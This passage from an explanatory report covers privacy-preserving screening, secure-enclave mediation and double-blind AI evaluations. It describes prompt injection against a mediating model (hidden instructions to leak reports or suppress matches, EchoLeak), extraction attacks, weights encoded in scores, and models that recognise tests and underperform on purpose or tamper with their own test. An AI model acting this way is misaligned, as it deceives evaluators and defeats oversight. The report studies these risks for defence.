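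Independent researchers later found weaknesses outside the cryptography. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code and found that the key servers and database could not reliably verify who was contacting them. A corrupt key server could therefore pose as an honest DNA company and use that company's allowance to probe the hazard list. Each company also set its own allowance, which could be enormous. Sherman and colleagues built a working version of the impersonation attack but rated the risk as low, partly because SecureDNA's staff watch for unusual traffic. Version 1.1.0 fixed the identity flaw.

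SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, since most of the hazards are already public. They disagreed, and pointed out that a much simpler design would do if the list didn't need protecting. AI developers should decide whether their own lists need protecting before they build anything. If only one side's list is sensitive, the other side can publish its own and let the first search it privately.

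SecureDNA also shows that a cheap and private tool doesn't guarantee wide use. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), no DNA company can credibly claim that checking sequences is too expensive, yet many still don't check. The benefit goes to the public, the company sees little risk to itself, and checking customers' identities costs more than checking sequences. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Coverage is higher by volume. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of one voluntary consortium screen about 80% of the DNA made worldwide, though an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't screen.

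*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), from the non-profit Sentinel Bio, reports that the White House published a national screening policy in November 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, has run monthly tests with SecureDNA and two other organisations since August 2025. Each test set has 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known to be harmless, and DNA companies can see how many they label correctly. AI developers could test a matching system in the same way, by planting entries that should match and others that should not.

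### Hash lists that depend on trust

Online platforms match a great deal of harmful material without PSI. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members add hashes of terrorist images and videos to a shared database, and each checks its own service for matches. They use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or resizes a picture. Platforms share hashes of child-abuse images in a similar way, which also lets them find matches without sending one another illegal pictures.

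In November 2023, an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, which covers accounts as well as images. Members share signals such as the usernames and email addresses of accounts that break their rules on child exploitation, because offenders often move from one service to another. During the pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared web links that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

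The technology does little to stop a member of these schemes from copying the list or guessing the data that produced a hash. The schemes rely on choosing members carefully, binding them by agreement and excluding those who abuse the list. This is reasonable because the entries describe threats that all members face and reveal little about any member's business. Frontier Model Forum members exchange jailbreaks on much the same basis. A shared list can also spread mistakes, since one company's wrong entry may lead several others to remove lawful material or ban an innocent person. Each member therefore needs to check a match before acting on it.

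PSI is worth the extra work when the entries that don't match are sensitive, such as unpatched vulnerabilities, secret test questions or customers who are only under suspicion.

### When the wording differs

Private set intersection (PSI) finds only exact matches, so it misses a harmful prompt that someone has reworded. SecureDNA partly solves the equivalent problem in DNA screening by adding to its list many mutated sequences that would probably still be dangerous. It also removes fragments that are common in harmless organisms, to avoid false alarms.

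Developers could treat text similarly by cutting it into overlapping runs of words. A 40-word test question contains 33 runs of eight words. If someone changes one word, at most eight of those runs change, so at least 25 still match. The developers would leave out common phrases. This should work well for leaked test questions, which people often copy almost exactly. However, a developer's training data may be enormous. If one processor core can mask 10,000 runs a second, masking a trillion runs would take 1,000 cores a little over a day, and the results would fill about 32 terabytes. It might be better for the developer to check only the parts of its data where a leak is likely.

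Cutting up text doesn't help match a prompt with its translation, or two engineers' accounts of the same incident. One engineer might write that "the agent obtained credentials it had not been given", and the other that "the model found a password in a log file and used it". Recognising that these could describe the same failure requires some understanding of what they mean.

### A language model that reads both sides

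A language model could compare the two accounts if both companies were willing to show it their reports. The model would run inside a secure enclave, and attestation would prove which model and instructions were running. It would read both reports and release only a limited answer. Shumailov and colleagues outlined this idea, and Duddu and He later built and tested a version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (September 2026).

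The researchers found that an enclave alone isn't enough, because the model can give away secrets in its answers. So they trained the model to resist requests for information its owner had marked as sensitive. A second model then checks each answer and, if it finds a leak, has the answer rewritten.

One of Duddu and He's tests resembled PSI by meaning. Each party held a set of short encyclopedia texts, and the model had to name the categories common to all the sets without revealing the texts. They tried three fairly small models and scored their accuracy with F1, which penalises both wrong and missing answers. A score of 0.67 could mean, for example, that a third of the categories named were wrong and a third of the correct ones were missing. They also attacked the models with queries designed to extract the private texts.

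| Model | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with protection | Attacks that leaked, without protection | Attacks that leaked, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

Unprotected models also leaked in 6% to 21% of ordinary queries, when nobody was attacking them. Protection reduced this to between 2% and 4%.

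The protected system was slow but usable. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took another 29.4. Producing the attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time. By comparison, Duddu and He cite a system that runs a model of similar size under MPC and takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) estimate that purely cryptographic methods slow computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

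Searching a large collection is harder because, if the model opened only the relevant reports, someone watching the machine's memory could work out which ones they were. In another test, Duddu and He therefore had the model read every record for each search, which took at least 1.9 seconds per record. At that speed, one search of 5,000 incident reports would take more than two and a half hours, although several parties could share one pass through the reports.

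The same arrangement could also mediate confidentially between two companies. Each would describe in ordinary language what it would accept, and the model would report only whether a deal was possible. MPC can do this when the terms are numbers, such as a price or a date, but a model could also handle a condition like "we would need an exception for safety research". Either company could still misstate its position to get better terms.

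### Ways the model could fail

One company could hide an instruction in its own incident report telling the model to quote the other side's reports in full. This could work because language models don't firmly separate the material they read from the instructions they follow. Forough and colleagues describe a 2025 attack called EchoLeak, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out private data without the user doing anything. An enclave offers no protection against this, since it would still run the model as it followed the hidden instruction. A company could also plant an instruction to report no match, which would hide an embarrassing incident without leaking anything. Duddu and He's leakage scores don't measure that kind of manipulation.

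Their low leakage rates may also understate the risk. The system used Qwen3-8B to catch leaks, and the same model judged whether an answer had leaked something indirectly. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of hint, it will miss the leak both during the test and when scoring it. The owners' sensitive facts, mainly names, places and similar details, were also marked in advance. In an incident report, the most revealing fact may be something nobody thought to mark, such as how long the company took to notice the incident. Small leakage rates also add up over repeated attacks. If each attack has an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 78% chance of extracting something.

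Limiting the model's answers more strictly would help more than improving the filter. If the model could reply only "same attack", "different attack" or "unsure", each reply could carry only one of three messages, even if a company took complete control of the model. The companies would also need to limit the number of questions, as they would with yes-or-no answers.

The remaining problem is the model's ordinary mistakes, which are harder to catch when nobody can see both documents. Suppose two companies have 200 incident reports each, and 20 incidents appear in both sets. The model has to compare 40,000 pairs. If it recognises 90% of the true matches and wrongly matches only 1% of the other pairs, it will report 18 real matches and about 400 false ones. Before relying on it, the companies should test it on invented reports whose correct matches they know. They should then treat each match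 as a reason to talk, and exchange the two reports under contract, starting with a few harmless details.

The two companies also have to agree on which model to use. Neither is likely to trust its rival's model, and a model that outsiders can inspect may be weaker than either company's best.

Companies could avoid some of these problems by each using their own model, on their own computers, to turn free-text reports into codes from an agreed list. The codes would cover the method of attack, the part of the system affected and the month. The companies could then run ordinary PSI on the combined codes, without any model seeing both sides' reports. But 50 methods, 20 parts and 12 months would give only 12,000 possible combinations, and a company could enter all of them to recover its rival's full list of codes. The limit on entries would therefore matter as much here as for internet addresses.

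## Testing a secret model with secret questions

When one organisation tests another's model, the evaluator wants to protect its questions, and the developer wants to protect the model's weights, which are very expensive to produce and are all that anyone would need to run a copy. Usually one of them has to trust the other with its secret. Testing through the developer's API, as in the cross-testing deal, reveals the questions to the developer. The alternative is for the developer to give the evaluator the weights.

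In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) propose double-blind evaluation, which puts the questions and the weights together in a secure enclave that neither side can look into. Models whose weights are public don't need it, because an evaluator can download them and test them on its own computers. Some outside evaluators get direct access to a closed model's weights for certain high-stakes tests, but Trask and colleagues know of none that has received a readable copy of a frontier model just to keep its questions secret.

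### Why the questions need protecting

A test becomes less useful once its questions get into a model's training data, a problem known as benchmark contamination. Suppose a model would refuse 90% of the harmful requests in a safety test. If its training data included 30% of those requests along with the correct refusals, it would refuse all of these and 90% of the rest. Its score would rise to 93%, although it would be no safer with requests it had never seen. This can happen by accident, since a developer might train on logs of old conversations without noticing that some of them were tests.

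Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined in 2024. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2026 that this contamination inflates scores more in larger models and when more test data has leaked. Trask and colleagues cite both results as reasons not to rely on contracts and promises alone.

Organisations that write tests increasingly keep some questions private. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions with a US government centre and kept them private because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has run about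 30 frontier models on these questions. If it reached any of them through an ordinary API, the questions' secrecy now depends on the developer keeping its promise to delete them.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from an owner they don't fully trust. An enclave makes it much harder for the owner to read a customer's data, or to run a different program and send back false results.

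The checks rely on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so a distant customer can tell a real chip from an imitation. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, none of the later checks can be trusted.

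The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. Someone who copied the memory or removed the disk should get only scrambled data.

Encrypted memory does little to protect data if the program running in it leaks that data. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote-login service left running, which an administrator could use to change the program after the customer had approved it. Enclaves therefore run cut-down versions of ordinary software, without support for a keyboard, screen or remote login, and with outgoing messages blocked or tightly limited.

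The customer still needs to know that this is the software in the enclave. The chip therefore "measures", or hashes, the software. As the machine starts, each layer hashes the next before handing control to it, from the basic start-up code through the operating system to the program that will run the test. The chip signs the list of hashes, and the signed list is the attestation.

A hash can show that a program hasn't changed, but not what the program does. To show that, the software's developers publish its source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who turns the source code into a working program gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as including the date in the file. With a reproducible build, an evaluator can read the code, build the program and work out what its hash should be, or leave this to someone it trusts. If somebody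 has swapped the program, a single honest person can expose the swap by rebuilding it and publishing the mismatch.

The evaluator makes three checks before it sends any questions:

- The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificate.
- The report must include a random number that the evaluator has just chosen, because otherwise someone could replay an old report.
- Every hash must match the expected one.

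The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so only the software it has checked can read the questions. Without this step, a dishonest operator could show a valid report from one machine and collect the questions on another.

Some trust is unavoidable because Intel and AMD don't publish the code built into their processors, so outsiders can't rebuild it. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud company can't alter it to attack one of them. They describe the overall system as close to needing no trust. The cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break its guarantee.

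Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and enclaves that cover only a computer's main processor leave GPU memory exposed. Forough and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's H100 chip extends the protection to the GPU. NVIDIA says this slows the chip by less than 5%, which is tiny compared with the slowdown from purely cryptographic methods.

### Hiding code as well as data

The two millionaires in Yao's puzzle could use an enclave instead of MPC. They would agree on a short program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both could read the program, check its hash and then send in their numbers.

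Testing an AI model is harder because the programs can also be secret. The developer supplies code that runs the model, which may reveal how the model works. The evaluator may supply scoring code that reveals what the evaluator is looking for. But if either side hides its code, the other has to trust its secrets to a program it can't read. The developer's code might send the questions back to the developer, and the evaluator's code might copy the model's weights.

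Trask and colleagues get around this by checking which functions the code calls. A program that runs a language model consists mostly of calls to small standard functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. These functions come from public libraries, so anyone can see which of them can send data over a network. The developer wants to hide how it combines them, so it can black out those parts of its code. A checking program then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator doesn't learn the design, but it knows that the hidden code can only do calculations on the evaluator's questions. The evaluator can black out parts of its scoring code in the same way.

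The list of functions doesn't control what leaves the enclave as the official result. An evaluator's hidden code could write a few of the model's weights into the last digits of a score. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits of information. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights contains 128 billion bits, so one rounded score would reveal almost nothing. A long unrounded number, or thousands of separate scores, could reveal more. Before they start, the two sides should agree on the form of the result and how many times the test can run.

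### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

The software that manages these steps is PySyft, which the non-profit OpenMined has been developing since 2017. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a simpler early use, in which outside researchers studied the video site Dailymotion without seeing the underlying data. The researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately favour highly suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed their proposal and code before it let them run anything.

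In 2024 OpenMined tried a double-blind test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's. The test ran in a secure enclave on a machine in Microsoft's cloud with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

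Each organisation first provided a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real assets. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, checked the enclave and sent it their files over encrypted connections. Only the researcher who started the test received the results, and the enclave then shut down.

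The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computation. People accounted for the other 96% or so of the time, even though everyone was on the same call. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was agreeing on the computation. That may well be right, but the test used a tiny model and only five questions, so it is a poor guide to how long the computing would take in a real test. The timing also excludes the time Anthropic and the institute spent getting internal approval to take part. Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

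In the rehearsal, Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's design, both of which a real test would need to hide. Beers and Toner still judged that the foundational research problems had been solved and that handling the largest models would mainly require engineering. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support of PySyft.

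### Gemini and the unseen prompts

The first test with real secrets came two years later. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model already on sale, in this way. MLCommons had earlier run encrypted medical-imaging models in the same kind of Google enclave, so the new element was the combination of a leading developer's closed model with someone else's closed test.

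In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

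The AVERI test ran on one rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure for such a test in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
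3. Both ask the enclave for its signed hashes and check them.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can supply a mock version of its files for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their real files and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts call only permitted functions, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed should get it.

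In a dispute, a developer that was paying for the machine could switch off the enclave to stop a test it had come to regret. It wouldn't know the score, though, unless the two sides had agreed to share the score with it.

In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary scores, but in this case AVERI held the keys to both the prompts and the model's answers. Its staff read and judged the answers, so they saw what a paying customer would see. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

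The paper gives no scores, and neither it nor Google's announcement reports how many prompts the evaluators used or how many harmful answers they found. The two evaluations show that organisations can carry out such a test, but they give the public no new information about whether Gemini is safe.

Half of the paper's 30 authors list a Google affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. AVERI was more independent. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for this work and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free API use from six companies, including Google DeepMind. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested that larger programmes could use a common industry fund, or let companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor.

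### What AVERI still had to trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three shortcomings. The first is that Gemini's code used some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering. Some of the code therefore went into the enclave without anyone outside Google inspecting it or checking it against the list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

They also couldn't offer a fully reproducible build. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the operating system it uses in these enclaves, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't produce an identical file. Finally, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The design in the same paper is stricter, requiring software that anyone can rebuild and having each side check the chip's report without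 relying on a central service.

These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the data centre, supplied the operating system and vouched for the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat, and this argument works best when the cloud company has no interest in the data. If Google had wanted the questions, it could have taken them without help from Intel or NVIDIA. It could have hidden a way to send them out in the code nobody inspected, or altered the operating system and vouched for the altered version.

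There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind, and it would have risked a lot for a set of test prompts. The enclave also protected AVERI from a more likely problem, in which an honest company's logging system saves the prompts and they later end up in its training data. AVERI was therefore well protected against accidents but less protected against a dishonest Google, for which it still relied partly on Google's reputation and on the number of employees who would have had to keep quiet.

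That might not satisfy a direct competitor. OpenAI would probably want a different arrangement if it were using questions about its own unsolved safety problems to test a Gemini model. The two companies could rent the enclave from someone else and check the signatures directly against the chip makers' certificates. An outside engineer could inspect Google's private code under a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 rehearsal was better in one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the cloud. But a neutral cloud is hard to find, since Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic.

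### When the hardware fails

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. Some attacks took data from parts of the processor that several programs share, and others deliberately caused faults. Side-channel attacks infer data from indirect clues, such as how long an operation takes. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues argue that these discoveries helped the technology mature. Chip makers can fix some flaws with an update. The attestation includes the version of the chip's built-in code, so an evaluator can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix.

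Physical attacks are harder to deal with. In 2025, university researchers with physical access to servers read secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves and forged some attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to withstand such attacks. This contradicts the simple description of an enclave as a box that even the machine's owner can't open. A forged attestation is particularly dangerous because an evaluator could make every check correctly and still send its questions to an ordinary computer.

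A cloud company has physical access to its own machines, so where the test runs affects who is at risk. In a Google data centre, the evaluator's questions are more exposed than Google's weights, which Google already has. In a third company's building, an attack on the machine could expose both the questions and the weights. Google might accept that risk for Flash-Lite but not for its best unreleased model. Guards, cameras and sealed equipment would help. Both sides could also send someone to watch the machine during the test, but that would remove much of the convenience of testing remotely.

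Language models also have their own side channel. They write one token at a time, so anyone who can time the model's work on each prompt can estimate the length of its answer. Refusals tend to be short, so an observer might work out roughly how many prompts the model refused without reading any of them. Forough and colleagues list this kind of leakage as an open problem. Evaluators could make it less informative by sending the prompts in random order and releasing all the answers together at the end.

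### Models that don't fit on one chip

A single H100 was enough for Flash-Lite but would not be enough for the largest models. A model with two trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. It would fill 50 chips with 80 gigabytes each, leaving no memory for the calculations. Loading the weights into the enclave over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take nearly an hour. The models that Duddu and He ran on one H100 had between seven and nine billion weights, less than 0.5% as many.

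With 50 chips, the evaluator has to check every machine and confirm that the connections between them are encrypted. Encryption still wouldn't hide when the chips send data to each other or how much. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that these traffic patterns could reveal information about the model's design. Large tests in other people's data centres are therefore riskier for the developer. Trask and colleagues say encrypted clusters are their next step.

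A developer could avoid the problem by offering a smaller or compressed version of its model, but the result would apply only to that version. For now the method works best on small models, but the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in large ones.

### What a blind score leaves out

The enclave hides the questions from the developer but not from the model. If the prompts look artificial, the model may recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real user. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, some models underperformed on purpose, and keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this.

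Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to look inside a model because its behaviour can vary with the setting in which it runs. They compare testing a model only through questions and answers to doing biology without a microscope. An evaluator with more access could, for example, watch which internal features become active as the model answers, or change those features and observe the effect. An enclave could make this access easier for developers to accept, because the evaluator could run its tools on the weights without taking a copy. But measurements of a model's internals reveal much more about it than a score does. Scientists also don't yet understand these models well enough for such tools to settle whether one is hiding something.

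Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also help when a model tries to tamper with its own test. If the model changed its weights or the software around it, the hashes would no longer match and the enclave could stop. The enclave would have to keep measuring during the test, because the basic procedure measures each layer only as it loads. Attestation would also do nothing about a model that misbehaves without changing any files.

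A model can also score well because the test is too small to reveal rare failures. If it gives no harmful answers to 300 secret prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million such requests from the public would produce 10,000 harmful answers.

Companies can also choose which scores to publish. One frontier developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each score by about two points in either direction, the best score will be about four points too high. An enclave would not prevent this, because a company could run 27 blind tests and publish only the best result. The evaluator can prevent it by announcing each test before it starts and publishing every result.

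Even secret questions may be too similar to ones a developer has already seen. AILuminate's public practice prompts cover the same kinds of danger as its private ones, so a developer can train on the public prompts and do well on the private ones without making its model safer in other ways. An evaluator can compare the two scores, but a gap may only mean that the private prompts are harder, and a model that does equally well on both may still fail on a danger that neither set includes.

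Keeping the questions secret also makes the results harder to use. If a developer learns only that its model gave harmful answers to 4% of the prompts, it can't fix the problem or challenge the grading without seeing some examples. The evaluator could reveal five of the failures and retire those prompts. It could also let a neutral expert who knows the questions review a sample of the grades, so that the developer doesn't have to trust the evaluator alone for the score.

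The main benefit of keeping the questions secret is that evaluators can reuse them. If they had to write new questions for every model, a higher score might only mean that the new questions were easier. With a protected set, they can compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's with another's. But a score from an enclave applies to the weights the developer loaded into it, and proving that customers use the same model requires a separate check.

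### Judging a double-blind test

Anyone deciding how much weight to give such a test, or whether to take part in one, can work through these points.

- **Control.** Find out who owns the model, the building, the operating system and the service that checks the attestation. If one company has several of these roles, ask what it could do without anyone else's help.
- **Hidden code.** Ask which parts of each side's code the other could not read, and whether every hidden part passed the check against the list of permitted functions.
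- **Builds.** Someone outside the two organisations should have rebuilt the software and obtained the same hashes.
- **Hardware.** Check that the chip's built-in code was up to date, and find out who could physically reach the machine.
- **Results.** The two sides should have fixed the form of the result, who receives it and the number of runs in advance. They should also have agreed to publish the score even if it was bad.
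- **Questions.** Ask how many there were, whether any model had processed them before, and how closely they resemble public practice material.
- **Grading.** Find out who judged the answers, who paid them, and whether the developer could appeal.
- **The model.** Ask whether the test included the filters that protect ordinary users, and whether the evaluator looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

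## Proving a claim and catching false inputs

Suppose developer C in the secret sum had eight serious incidents but entered two. The protocol would have given a total of 15 instead of 21, and neither A nor B would have noticed. A protocol that hides inputs also hides false ones, so rivals need other ways to ensure that developers enter true figures.

### Making records harder to falsify

A developer can have its systems sign data at the source. For example, the server that runs a safety test could sign each result immediately, using a key that the company's managers can't reach. Changing a result later would make its signature invalid. But signing doesn't help if the result was misleading from the start, such as when an engineer ran the test on a different model. The company may also be able to obtain the key if it owns the server.

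A developer can also commit to its records before anyone knows what the questions will be. For example, C could publish a commitment to its incident file every Friday. If its rivals ask in March how many of January's incidents involved an AI agent exceeding its permissions, C can no longer change January's file to get the answer it wants. When C enters its count, it has to prove that the count matches the committed file, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't reveal the file. C could still have written a false file in January, especially if it guessed what its rivals would ask. It could also commit to several versions and later use the most flattering one, so the group should accept only one commitment per company per week.

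Outside records make it harder for C to lie, because its account would have to match documents it doesn't control, such as customers' complaints, court filings and electricity bills. A large customer could use private set intersection (PSI) to check that its own complaints appear in C's file without seeing the rest. But outside records are incomplete, and a near miss that only C's engineers saw won't appear in them.

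In a random audit, an outsider picks a few records and examines them in full, so C exposes a small part of its file to one auditor instead of the whole file to its rivals. The auditor needs evidence beyond the records, such as the original conversation logs, because a well-written false record looks just like a true one.

Audits also make penalties more effective. As with a breach of contract, raising the chance of being caught from 5% to 95% cuts the loss needed to deter cheating from 20 times the gain to about 1.05 times. This assumes that the person who falsifies a record cares about the company's loss, which may not be true of a manager trying to protect a bonus.

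Employees may know about incidents that were never recorded. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who report the lie. Such a law might not cover a false figure given to a competitor, so the companies' contract could let staff report false entries directly to the auditor and forbid retaliation. But if only three people knew about an incident, their employer could easily work out who had reported it.

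### Why missing records are harder to catch

Suppose C had 20 incidents and left five out of its file. An auditor who samples the file can only pick from the other 15, which are all genuine, so every check succeeds. If C had altered the five records instead, the auditor could pick one of them and compare it with the original logs. To find an omission, the auditor has to start with evidence of an incident from another source and check whether the file includes that incident.

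C's software can number its records and include in each one the hash of the previous record, so that deleting a record leaves a visible break in the chain. But this doesn't reveal incidents that nobody recorded.

An auditor can sometimes estimate how many records are missing. Suppose customers, insurers and news reports mention eight incidents at C, and six of them are in its file. This suggests that the file contains about three quarters of C's incidents, so its 15 records imply a true total of about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but C is more likely to record the incidents that outsiders notice, so the estimate will probably be too low. With only eight incidents, it will also be very rough.

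Omissions are easier to detect in records of computing. A developer with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If its log accounts for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million were either idle time or work missing from the log. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from 2026, includes this kind of resource accounting among its defences against evasion. The method works only if the auditor knows how many chips the developer has. It can't be used to check incident records, because nobody knows in advance how many incidents there should be.

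### Auditing a training log

A developer can cut a training run into segments of, say, 100 steps each. The log for each segment would hold the model's weights at the start and end, the training data and the settings. The developer commits to the whole log with a Merkle tree, hashing each segment and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any segment changes this final hash. In a log of about a million segments, the developer can prove that a particular segment belongs to the log by revealing only that segment and 20 hashes.

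Suppose the developer has falsified 1% of the segments. Each segment the auditor picks at random has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance of finding at least one false segment in 300 picks is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The number of checks depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the log.

| Share of segments falsified | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
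|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the run has 100,000 segments, repeating 300 of them takes 0.3% of the original computing. The auditor must choose the segments after the developer has committed to the log, because a developer that knew which segments would be checked could falsify the others. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the auditor sign the final entry of the log before opening the random number that selects the checks.

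Random checks are unlikely to catch a developer who needs to falsify only one segment. The developer could secretly train a model elsewhere and swap in its weights at a single point in the log. If one segment in a log of 100,000 is false, checking 300 at random would find it only 0.3% of the time. The auditor should therefore also check that every segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with, which only requires comparing hashes. The developer would then have to make the swap within a segment, where it would probably cause an unusually large change in the weights. The auditor can add the segments with the largest changes to the random sample.

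### Running a segment again

To check a segment, the auditor loads the starting weights and the data, repeats the steps and hashes the result. If the developer used different data, skipped some steps or invented the final weights, the hash will almost certainly not match the one in the log.

An honest developer can fail this test too, because computers round their results and the order of a calculation can affect the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each addition of 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A GPU divides long sums among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results may vary from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but they carry forward because each training step builds on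 the last, and even a tiny difference changes the hash completely.

If the auditor accepts results that are only close, a dishonest developer could hide small changes within the tolerance. The alternative is to make the hardware always add numbers in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100 chips. Fixing the order is harder when developers split each layer across several chips, as they often do with large models. Existing settings that guarantee the same result then reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose special software to avoid this loss, but it still has to be built.

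Repeating inference, in which a finished model answers questions, may be easier. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions two obstacles: the order in which numbers are added, and the way some models send each token to only a few of their specialised parts. Cankaya, who wrote a paper on exact repetition, is more optimistic in a comment on the *System overview* proposal. Cankaya found that inference repeated under fixed conditions gave identical results, even on different machines, except where several operations updated the same number at the same time. The auditor would still need to know exactly which software and settings the developer used.

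Whoever repeats the work also needs the weights and the data, so a rival can't do it. A neutral auditor could, preferably on a computer with no outside connection. The *System overview* provisionally ranks this option first, with zero-knowledge proofs second if they mature. Another option is to repeat the sampled work inside a secure enclave. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that does this for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). The system adds 11% to 36% to the training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, it must also store 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

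If two parties repeat the same run and get different results, a referee can settle the dispute with little computation. The referee compares their results halfway through, then keeps halving the stretch in which the results first diverge. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step where they disagree, and the referee has to repeat only that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest.

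### How a machine-learning proof works

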